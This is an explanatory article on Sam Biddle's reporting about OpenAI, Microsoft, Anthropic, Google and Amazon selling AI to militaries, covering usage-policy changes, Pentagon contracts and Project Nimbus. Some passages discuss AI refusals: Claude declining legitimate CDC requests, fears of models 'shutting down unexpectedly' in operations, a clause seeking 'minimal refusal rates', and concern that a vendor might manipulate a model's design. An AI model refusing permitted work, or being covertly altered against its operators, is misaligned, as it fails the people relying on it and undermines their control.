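# Sam Biddle's reporting on AI companies, military contracts and surveillance

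## Sam Biddle and the report on OpenAI's deleted military ban

In January 2024 Sam Biddle, the senior technology reporter at the American investigative news site The Intercept, published *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*. He reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had removed the ban from its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its products. The deleted words had seemed to rule out sales to any armed force, including the US Department of Defense.

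Biddle made his name at Gawker Media, a group of news and gossip sites. By his own summary, he was a senior reporter at Gizmodo, editor of Valleywag and a senior writer at Gawker. He moved to The Intercept in June 2016, days after Gawker declared bankruptcy following lawsuits backed by the investor Peter Thiel, as Mullin (2016) reported for the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit. Announcing the appointment, The Intercept complained that Silicon Valley had not received enough "adversarial coverage". Biddle's adversarial coverage since then has mostly compared what companies promise with what they sell.

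Biddle works largely from documents. These include public policy pages, which companies edit without much notice, and procurement documents, in which a government body states what it wants to buy, why, or from whom. He used procurement documents for the Africa Command story described below and for another on Special Operations Command's search for software to make fake online personas. Such documents show what an agency bought or planned to buy, but seldom how anyone used it. He also uses leaks, and The Intercept sues under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and go to court if an agency withholds them. One such suit produced more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's AI contracts, the basis of The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

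The Intercept is also suing OpenAI. It filed the suit on February 28, 2024, about seven weeks after the policy change, and named Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, as a co-defendant. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Sued by Media Outlets Under Digital Copyright Law* (2024), The Intercept accused the companies of removing authors' names and other copyright information from articles used to train ChatGPT. In November 2024 a judge dismissed the claims against Microsoft and one of the two against OpenAI, but let the claim over the removed information go forward, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc. v. Open AI Inc* (2025). The Intercept disclosed the suit in its later stories on OpenAI, and in September 2026 it described the case as ongoing. The January report came before the suit, so the suit cannot have influenced it. Readers of the later stories have some reason to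 trust the documents more than The Intercept's descriptions of OpenAI.

### The wording before and after

| | Until January 10, 2024 | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | No use of the service "to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | "weapons development" given as an example | "develop or use weapons" given as an example |
| Armed forces | "military and warfare" given as an example | No mention |

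The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* includes screenshots of both versions, and they match Biddle's account. The new weapons ban is slightly broader than the old one because it covers use as well as development. The deleted military ban depended on who the customer was, regardless of what that customer wanted to do.

It is unclear how much force the old ban had. Biddle had raised the question eight months earlier in The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023). An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite pictures for the armed forces and spy agencies, had told a conference that his office expected to use "ChatGPT sort of stuff" to help its analysts. OpenAI's policy at the time forbade military uses and "high risk government decision-making". When Biddle asked whether the company would enforce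 the policy in this case, a spokesperson sent him a link to it and declined to comment further.

OpenAI gave two explanations for the deletion that do not fit together well. The first was about readability. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", such as "Don't harm others". He would not say whether that principle covered all military use, but he said that no one, including the military, could use OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property.

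OpenAI gave a second explanation, based on its business, after Biddle had published. In Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, the company said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. It said it had not been clear whether the word "military" in the old policy allowed this work. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" in an interview at Davos for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). She also mentioned early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

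Within a week, OpenAI had conceded the story's main point, that the edit changed what the company was willing to do. OpenAI used the word "already" about its DARPA work four days after the new policy took effect, which suggests that the work began while the ban still stood.

The experts Biddle consulted all thought the change loosened OpenAI's policy, but for different reasons. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use, thought the policy had shifted its focus from safety to legality. The old text listed prohibited uses, while the new one emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law", which permits much of warfare. She also expected the errors and biases of large language models (software trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language) to add to civilian casualties. Lucy Suchman, an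 anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought that replacing "military and warfare" with "weapons" left OpenAI free to support the systems around weapons. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, was concerned that the change came while militaries were using AI to choose targets in Gaza, and that the new text was too vague to show how OpenAI meant to enforce it.

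These are committed critics, and Biddle quotes the same few in story after story. Suchman's reading has still held up well, because she made a prediction about what the new wording would permit, and OpenAI's second explanation confirmed part of it within days.

### Whether the change was "unannounced"

Biddle called the deletion "unannounced", though OpenAI did tell the public that it had rewritten the policy. The changelog at the foot of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still has an entry for January 10, 2024, which describes an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". The company used nearly the same words in a blog post that The Independent quoted. Neither statement indicated that OpenAI had removed the military ban.

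People who track companies' terms did not always notice the deletion. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, a summary of the rewrite for the Open Terms Archive project, described the universal rules as the existing restrictions, rephrased and with examples added, and did not mention the military. The Information judged that the change had mostly gone unnoticed until The Intercept's story. It is therefore fair to call the deletion unannounced, but not the rewrite as a whole. Biddle's article kept the two distinct, reporting that the edit was part of a major revision and quoting the company's reasons for it.

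OpenAI has since introduced an approval requirement. Under the policy in force since November 20, 2026, customers may not use its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use", nor for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval". A 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* already required approval for national security and intelligence purposes. The company may also grant chosen partners exceptions to some of its other restrictions, case by case. The policy still does not use the word "military", but military customers, whom the 2023 version appeared to rule out, can now seek approval.

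### "Killing-adjacent" work

Biddle's January article contains an argument as well as a finding, and most of his later reporting on the subject leans on it. He grants at the outset that nothing OpenAI then sold could kill anyone directly, since ChatGPT cannot fly a drone or fire a missile. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. A military exists to fight. It kills, or it maintains the capacity to kill.
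2. Fighting depends on a great deal of work that is not violent, such as writing code, processing orders for supplies and analysing intelligence. Biddle calls these tasks "killing-adjacent".
3. A large language model can do some of that work.
4. So a company that supplies the model aids the killing, even if its software never touches a weapon.

If this is right, a rule that forbids weapons but permits military use does not deliver what "Don't harm others" appears to promise. Biddle states the conclusion a little more carefully than the version above. He writes that OpenAI would be aiding "an institution whose main purpose is lethality", which is not quite the same as aiding everything that institution does.

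The argument is weakest where it moves from "the military needs this" to "this is part of the killing". If helping the institution counts as helping with the killing, then the Pentagon's caterer, bootmaker, power company and spreadsheet vendor are all implicated, and hardly anyone believes that a spreadsheet vendor takes part in an airstrike. This objection doesn't affect the argument's first three steps. Suchman's comments contain the best reply. She argues that a weapon belongs to a larger system that includes command and control, so a firm that builds the rest of the system cannot disclaim responsibility for the weapon. That system includes software for sorting intelligence but not catering. The reply works, but it makes the question depend on how close a task comes to the use of force, rather than on who the customer is. On that view, OpenAI's old ban was too broad, and its new one drew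 the line in the wrong place.

Defensive work challenges the premise that lethality is all that matters. Software that finds and fixes flaws in open-source code protects hospitals and power grids as much as it protects the army, and preventing a veteran's suicide doesn't help anyone fight. OpenAI picked examples that favor its case, but they are real, and a blanket ban would arguably have blocked them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is a hard case because better analysis of satellite pictures would serve all of its uses at once. By the agency's own description, which Biddle quoted in 2023, people rely on it to locate targets and fight wars, but also to respond to natural disasters and navigate with a phone.

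Biddle also leaves a premise unstated, that an AI company ought to refuse to help a military kill. Someone who thinks a country may defend itself by force can accept all four steps and still want the sale to go ahead. OpenAI now holds roughly this position. The company says in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that democracies should be able to use AI to protect people and respond to threats, and it singles out cyber defence and biological security as fields where AI can favour defenders. It adds in the accompanying principles that democracies should not go without such tools while their adversaries use them.

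OpenAI also concedes much to Biddle in the same principles. It rejects "a categorical distinction between offense and defense" because one capability can serve either, and it does not rule out uses related to targeting so long as people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. In 2024 the company had defended its new policy by pointing to work that looked nothing like war. By July 2026 it accepted that its models might be used in military operations, including offensive ones, and was arguing about the conditions. Biddle has largely won the narrow argument that work that touches no weapon can be part of fighting, but his documents cannot settle whether it is wrong to do that work.

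### A slide about DALL-E

Two of Biddle's later stories show how the distinction between weapons use and military use applies to actual products. The first describes a sales pitch called "Generative AI with DoD Data," which Microsoft employee Nehemiah Kuhns presented at a Pentagon training seminar in Los Angeles on October 17, 2023, while OpenAI's ban was still in place. One slide listed uses for OpenAI's tools, which Microsoft resells, including "Using the DALL-E models to create images to train battle management systems." DALL-E was OpenAI's image generator. A battle management system is software that gives commanders a picture of a fight and lets them coordinate artillery, airstrikes and troop movements.

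The journalist Jack Poulson found the slides on the public website of a contractor that had left the seminar's files there. He recounts in *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* that he came across them through a Google search about a different company. Biddle covered the slide in April 2024, in The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military*, and explained that it probably referred to using DALL-E to make training images. Software that spots enemy equipment from the air has to learn from many pictures, and real ones may be scarce, so DALL-E could produce thousands of fake aerial views of landing strips or tank columns.

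Biddle's argument is strongest where DALL-E's images are used to train another program that helps an officer find targets. A lawyer could argue that this doesn't amount to using OpenAI's tools to "develop or use weapons", since nobody involved handles a weapon. Suchman called that distinction "spurious" because the work contributes to preparation for war. The comparison with caterers does little to defend OpenAI here, because the purpose of the work is to find targets.

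The evidence for actual use is weaker. Microsoft confirmed it had pitched the idea but said it had not begun to carry it out. It called this a "potential" use, without explaining why the slide had described such uses as "common". OpenAI said it had no part in the presentation and had not discussed those uses with US defence agencies. The idea may not have been a good one. Khlaaf pointed out that models tend to get worse when developers train them on machine-made data, and that DALL-E could not reliably draw the right number of fingers. Biddle and Poulson did establish that a Microsoft salesman thought this a natural thing to offer the Pentagon when OpenAI's published rules forbade it.

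### Whose rules apply to a resold model

Kuhns could offer it because Microsoft runs copies of OpenAI's models on Azure, its own cloud service, and sells access to them itself. Customers who want the models there sign a contract with Microsoft, not OpenAI. Microsoft told The Intercept that a Pentagon office using DALL-E or another OpenAI model this way would have to follow Microsoft's usage policies, not OpenAI's. Microsoft has sold to armed forces for decades and has never claimed to avoid military work.

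OpenAI's rules may also have been looser in practice than on paper. According to Poulson, Kuhns said on a podcast in September 2023 that Microsoft had agreed to let federal customers opt out of guardrails it placed on the models for commercial users. When Poulson asked whether this got around the ban on military uses, OpenAI said it offered no opt-outs from its own policies and referred questions about Microsoft's policies to Microsoft. Poulson thinks the arrangement gave OpenAI both revenue and "plausible deniability". It plainly had that effect, though he has no document showing that anyone designed it to.

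All this somewhat changes the meaning of the January 2024 deletion. Microsoft had begun selling GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, to defence customers in June 2023, seven months before the ban disappeared. The ban had governed what OpenAI sold under its own name, and the Pentagon could already get access through Microsoft. OpenAI has since tightened its rules, and from November 2026 platforms that give third parties direct access to its models need its approval. But according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), existing agreements continue to apply, so it is not clear that the new rule changes anything for Microsoft.

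### Africa Command's purchase

The second story is about a sale that did go through. In late 2024 Biddle obtained a US Africa Command (AFRICOM) procurement document dated September 30, 2024. AFRICOM is one of the combatant commands, the military headquarters that direct American operations in a region or field. The document explains why it wanted to buy cloud computing from Microsoft without inviting other bids. As The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* reports, the command listed "OpenAI tools" among the features that made Microsoft's service "essential" to its mission. It wrote that without Microsoft's AI tools, it would struggle to draw useful findings from its data and could make decisions more slowly. The Pentagon's information systems agency approved the request. The price is redacted, but the approval puts it below $15 million.

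OpenAI replied that it "does not have a partnership with US Africa Command" and referred questions to Microsoft, which did not immediately respond. Because Microsoft resells OpenAI's technology, the reply was accurate but gave the public almost no information.

Biddle's headline is defensible, but it makes the purchase sound larger than it was. The sum covers a bundle of cloud services, and outsiders don't know what share, if any, paid for OpenAI's models. An office that wants to skip competitive bidding also has a strong incentive to call one vendor's features essential, because that is how it gets permission. The document does not specify which models the command received, whether its staff enabled them, or what they used them for. Two of the needs that AFRICOM listed, "search" and "unified analytics for data processing", could mean sorting intelligence on militants in Somalia or finding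 old travel forms.

This case falls somewhere between the caterer and the battle management system as a test of Biddle's argument. AFRICOM trains allied armies and holds joint exercises, but it also runs drone bases and carries out airstrikes. Biddle describes its mission as "one of killing", which repeats the first step of his argument and won't persuade readers who doubted that step in January.

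Biddle also recalls a 2018 AFRICOM strike in Somalia that followed months of work on the target. AFRICOM announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians, but a secret military inquiry, which The Intercept obtained under FOIA, found that the strike had killed at least three civilians, including a woman and her four-year-old daughter. A command that handles information this badly might kill fewer bystanders with better tools, or it might kill more if the tools invent things and officers trust them. Khlaaf was worried about the second possibility when she called the purchase "extremely alarming". Neither the slide nor the purchase document records how the tools were used, so they don't show whether either happened.

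In October 2024, Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) reported that OpenAI had teamed up with Carahsoft, a firm that helps government agencies buy quickly from private suppliers, in the hope of winning Pentagon work. Nine months later, OpenAI signed a contract directly with the Pentagon, which left it to negotiate the limits on military use itself.

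## The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies and the limits they contain

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Elon Musk's xAI, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". This was a change of position for OpenAI, which had deleted its ban on military use the year before, and for Google, which in 2025 dropped a pledge not to supply AI for surveillance or for technologies mainly meant to injure people, according to The Intercept.

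AI companies now speak of "red lines", uses they say they will not allow, mainly mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a public dispute over whether a supplier may hold a military customer to such limits.

### Anthropic's refusal

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a policy that by January 2026 allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At the time, the Pentagon saw no security risk in those limits and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance.

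In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil, officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its own restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, which would shut it out of sensitive defence systems, or perhaps to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the military. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. OpenAI signed its own deal for classified networks the same day.

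In his statement, Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He included many insults, but he also made a serious argument that elected officials and the law should decide how a country fights, and that a software vendor should have no say. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. No military would want to depend on such calls during a war. But the court treated what Anthropic's leaders had said as an offer to be flexible about the two limits, and found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in operations.

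Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He said it set one limit because Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control, and the other, on surveillance, because AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address". The surveillance argument is central to the disagreement with OpenAI, because a promise to follow the law does not limit much if the law is out of date.

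### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27, 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The Pentagon had hurt its own case on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, when Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about new contract language.

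A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found no retaliation and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Intercept's September stories report that a judge overturned the designation, which is true of only one of the two.

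Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

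The judges disagree partly over what Anthropic could do to the Pentagon. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that the company cannot alter, watch or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. The appeals majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", which the company could also do before delivery, while training the next version. Lin would presumably answer that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. How much that testing would catch is a technical question that the government's record, by her account, does not address.

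Lin also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. So a company can refuse to sell unless the Pentagon accepts its red lines, but it can't make the Pentagon buy on those terms. The litigation is about how far the government may punish a company for refusing.

Anthropic also had no way to check that the Pentagon kept to the limits while the contract lasted. Lin called the limits "purely contractual". The Intercept cites a March report in The Wall Street Journal that US Central Command had used Claude in bombing Iran, including to identify targets. This did not necessarily cross a red line, since people may have chosen what to strike. But when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

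### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI says it solved this problem. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two red lines as Anthropic's and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI says the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic rejected, but OpenAI argues that its protection comes from how it delivers the models. They run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI controls and updates, and staff with security clearances stay involved. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

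This argument is better than its critics usually allow, because a company that runs the software has at least some chance of noticing a forbidden use. Anthropic, by its own account, did not have that chance. OpenAI also says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, and that a cloud-only contract rules this out. That seems right for a drone that has lost its connection, but less obviously right for one that is still connected. The cloud-only rule also doesn't prevent an officer from asking a model which building to hit.

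OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes cannot loosen it. The clauses it has published give a date for one Pentagon directive, but they don't tie the other laws and policies to their current versions. The unpublished parts of the contract may do so.

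On surveillance, the original text prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced two additions on March 2. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". The second states the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the wording but had not formally signed it.

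### "Intentionally", "deliberate" and "applicable laws"

Biddle criticized these additions in *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, published in The Intercept on March 8. He argues that each qualifying phrase has a history in American intelligence that shows how officials interpret it.

Biddle thinks the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" adds little because the government says this about every programme it runs. When Edward Snowden leaked documents on the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, the White House called the programmes legal. The word "intentionally" reminds Biddle of James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, who told the Senate that year that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. The Snowden documents showed that it routinely did. Officials call much of this "incidental collection", meaning that the agency gathered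 Americans' data while targeting foreigners. The agency knows this will happen and has long held that it is legal. Biddle thinks the word "deliberate" leaves room for the same kind of collection, and he notes that the contract language OpenAI released does not define "tracking", "surveillance" or "monitoring".

Commercial location data shows how this could work. Phone apps record where people go, and brokers sell the records. In 2021 the New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought such data on Americans without a warrant, and the Pentagon said its lawyers had approved. A hypothetical case today would be an intelligence officer at a combatant command loading a broker's file into an OpenAI model.

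- If the officer asks where a named American went last week, the March wording forbids it fairly clearly, even though the Pentagon bought the data.
- If the officer asks which phones spent time near a suspected foreign agent, and where each of them goes at night, the answer may be a list of several hundred Americans' homes. The officer can say that the agent was the target and the Americans were incidental.
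- If the file lists device numbers instead of names, a lawyer could also argue that it isn't "personal or identifiable information" at all.

Biddle is right that the wording leaves room for what most readers would call mass surveillance. But he gives OpenAI too little credit on bought data, which the March text mentions and the February text did not. A word like "intentionally" is also hard to avoid. Without one, the Pentagon would breach the contract whenever an American turned up in a file about someone else, which no intelligence office could promise to prevent. A tighter clause could have restricted what the officer may do with Americans' records once they appear, whatever the purpose of the search, but OpenAI has published no such clause.

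His more damaging evidence concerns how well OpenAI understands what the government considers lawful, which matters because the company accepts "all lawful purposes". Someone on X asked Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale. She replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". Biddle cited a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that describes the Pentagon doing it.

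Biddle also questions the statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. Altman did not publish a clause saying this, and neither of the two additions contains one. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told Biddle he did not believe the contract included such a clause. He also doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling files on private citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance".

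Carson, one of the main critics in the piece, co-founded Public First, a super PAC (a political spending group) that campaigns for AI safety regulation and gets part of its money from Anthropic. The Intercept added this on March 12, four days after publication. It should have disclosed the connection from the start, because the article is about a contract that OpenAI won as Anthropic lost its own. Another critic in the article, the former Justice Department lawyer Alan Rozenshtein, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case on March 13, too late for the article to mention. Anyone can check the argument about wording against the published clauses, but Carson's hunch about the NSA provision rests on his own judgment, so readers should discount it somewhat.

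Biddle concludes that the wording will bind officials only as far as they choose to let it. If so, the explicit bans that Anthropic demanded would also have done little, especially since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. Explicit bans are still better than vague ones, because an official who breaks one can less easily call it a misunderstanding, and a whistleblower or judge can point to a definite rule. That benefit is smaller than Anthropic's supporters or OpenAI's critics tend to suggest.

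### More than 400 pages

Six months later The Intercept obtained some of the contract records, which it reported on in September 2026. They cover the July 2025 contracts with all four companies, along with later amendments. The government redacted them heavily, but they show that the Pentagon was buying much more than access to software.

Under all four agreements, the companies advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and brief it on their models' performance and possible future developments. In return, they may receive test data for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. The companies' engineers and policy staff take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The companies also forecast the risks of their own future models, which Heidy Khlaaf thinks they are unfit to do. Google has extra duties, including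 seminars on "responsible AI" and briefings on how adversaries use the technology.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The contract passages that The Intercept quotes are milder. They list "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems" as areas of work, and autonomous systems can include supply trucks as well as weapons. Goodfriend's argument that this closeness is in tension with the companies' talk of firm limits is stronger, because a supplier that helps write the customer's strategy and hopes for the next contract has reasons not to look too hard for violations.

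The amendment OpenAI signed on February 27, which bears most directly on its claims, provides for company engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, where they will help government staff set up and use the system. OpenAI has publicly described its cleared staff as a safeguard. The same people may well do both jobs, but someone assigned to make the system useful to a command is not an obvious choice to police it.

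The government blacked out the entire section headed "System Oversight," which might explain how OpenAI handles this. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who watches for misuse, what they can see, whether OpenAI may block a request during an operation, or what happens if it and the Pentagon disagree. The government also hid the descriptions of products and services that later amendments added. The document predates the March 2 additions by three days, so it cannot show whether the Pentagon signed them. OpenAI told The Intercept in September that its signed agreement reflects its three red lines.

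The documents released about Google and xAI have no oversight section. The omission may mean little, because in September The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks.

Congress has had trouble getting the terms too. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In a letter to Hegseth that July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the agreements except that they permit "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text and asked whether the Pentagon uses AI to analyse purchased location data.

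### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that an updated contract among the released papers, labelled P00003, required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models". The contract defined these as models "designed for national security use cases" that have "minimal refusal rates", meaning they rarely decline to do what a user asks. If the clause is genuine, it would weaken OpenAI's claim that its software keeps the Pentagon within limits. A separate document, which both OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

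OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the released text appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the clause, and that the signed version does not include it.

The government has given The Intercept conflicting accounts of the released document. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the records lawsuit first confirmed that it was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed time to investigate. A Pentagon official then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full explanation and stopped replying. Days after the withdrawal, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but did not say when.

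The Intercept has good reasons for its doubts. It had asked only for final contracts and had told the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. But the signed page is a separate document, so both signatures could belong to a different text of P00003. OpenAI's denial is also categorical, and would be reckless if a court case might soon produce the signed version. The Pentagon's denial is narrower. Its spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would still be true if an amendment had removed it from an earlier contract. The February 27 amendment has a section under the same heading about Mission Models, but the government has redacted its entire text.

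Both sides' accounts do imply that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but it's less clear how bad that is. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something milder, because ordinary safeguards get in the way of legitimate government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A military planner would run into more refusals. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes.

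OpenAI wrote in February that it would not supply "guardrails off" models or remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. A model that seldom refuses requests could fit that promise if it still refused the few that cross the red lines. The phrase "minimal refusal rates" doesn't specify those requests, and the released documents don't describe them. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had handed over the version it calls correct.

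## Surveillance and deception by governments

Five years before Anthropic and OpenAI argued with the Pentagon over limits on how their AI could be used, Google accepted a contract that let it set very few. In April 2021 the Israeli Finance Ministry announced Project Nimbus, a deal worth about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon supply the government with cloud computing and AI services. The ministry said at the time that the customers would include "the defense establishment". Google maintains that the contract is not aimed at weapons or intelligence work, but since 2022 Biddle has published a series of documents that cast doubt on this claim.

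### What Nimbus offers, and to whom

Biddle's first source was a training website for Nimbus users that anyone could open. Jack Poulson, who later found the DALL-E slide, noticed the address in Israeli contracting papers and passed it on. Biddle described the site's slides and videos in The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022). They covered the full range of AI tools in Google's cloud, including face detection, object tracking and "sentiment analysis", which supposedly reads emotions from pictures, speech and writing.

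Face detection software only detects that a picture contains a face and does not identify the person, and Google had limited its ready-made image tool to detection. AutoML, another product covered in the training, probably matters more. It lets a customer train a new model on its own data, then download the model and run it on a phone or traffic camera, where Google cannot see it. Israel already held a great deal of surveillance data on Palestinians, so it could in principle use AutoML to train the face recognition that Google did not sell ready-made.

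Google's emotion detection software looks more foolish than sinister. In the company's own demonstration, it analyzed the grinning face at the entrance to Sydney's Luna Park and rated every emotion on its list "very unlikely". A Google engineer answered "In principle: Yes" when someone at a training webinar asked whether Nimbus could help tell if a person was lying.

Google did not reply to Biddle's questions. Most of the material was standard training material that Google gives to any cloud customer, so it shows what Google offered and that the Ministry of Defense could order it, but not what anyone ordered.

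Biddle learned of two more military customers from a 63-page Israeli procurement document, which he reported on in *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (The Intercept, 2024). An appendix lists organisations that must buy through Nimbus, including the state-owned arms makers Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). Rafael makes the Spike missile and IAI makes the Heron drone, both of which Israel has used in Gaza. The headline slightly overstates the requirement, because the firms must use Google or Amazon only if they need cloud services, and two government committees can grant exemptions. The document does not specify which services the firms would buy, or from which of the two companies.

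The Intercept's *As Israel Bombed Gaza, Amazon Did Business With Its Bomb-Makers* (2025) cites internal Amazon records showing that the company sold software to both firms in 2024 and 2025. Israel's Ministry of Defense bought access to Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition tool, including for an open-source intelligence project of the army's Central Command. Rafael bought access to Anthropic's Claude through an Amazon service that resells other companies' models.

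Amazon declined to comment. Anthropic, whose rules forbid using Claude to design or develop weapons, replied that all customers must follow its usage policy, and did not answer questions about Rafael. The sale did not necessarily lead to a violation, since a missile maker could have used Claude for office work such as email and payroll. But Anthropic was relying on a written rule to restrain a weapons company that it reached through a reseller. OpenAI was in roughly the same position when Microsoft pitched DALL-E to the Pentagon.

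### "Not directed at" weapons

Google routinely says that Nimbus is "not directed at" secret or highly sensitive work, or at military work related to weapons or intelligence. In 2024, Biddle asked how that could be true when the contract's customers included arms makers, and a spokesperson repeated the statement. She also said that Google would not build AI for weapons or mass surveillance, a pledge the company dropped the following year.

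The sentence may be literally accurate. According to internal Google reports that Biddle obtained for The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), Nimbus would handle unclassified work from the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service. Classified work would go through a second contract, code-named "Natrolite". Google did not respond when Biddle asked whether it was involved in Natrolite. "Directed at" also describes a contract's purpose, so a weapons maker could use general computing services under a contract that isn't directed at weapons.

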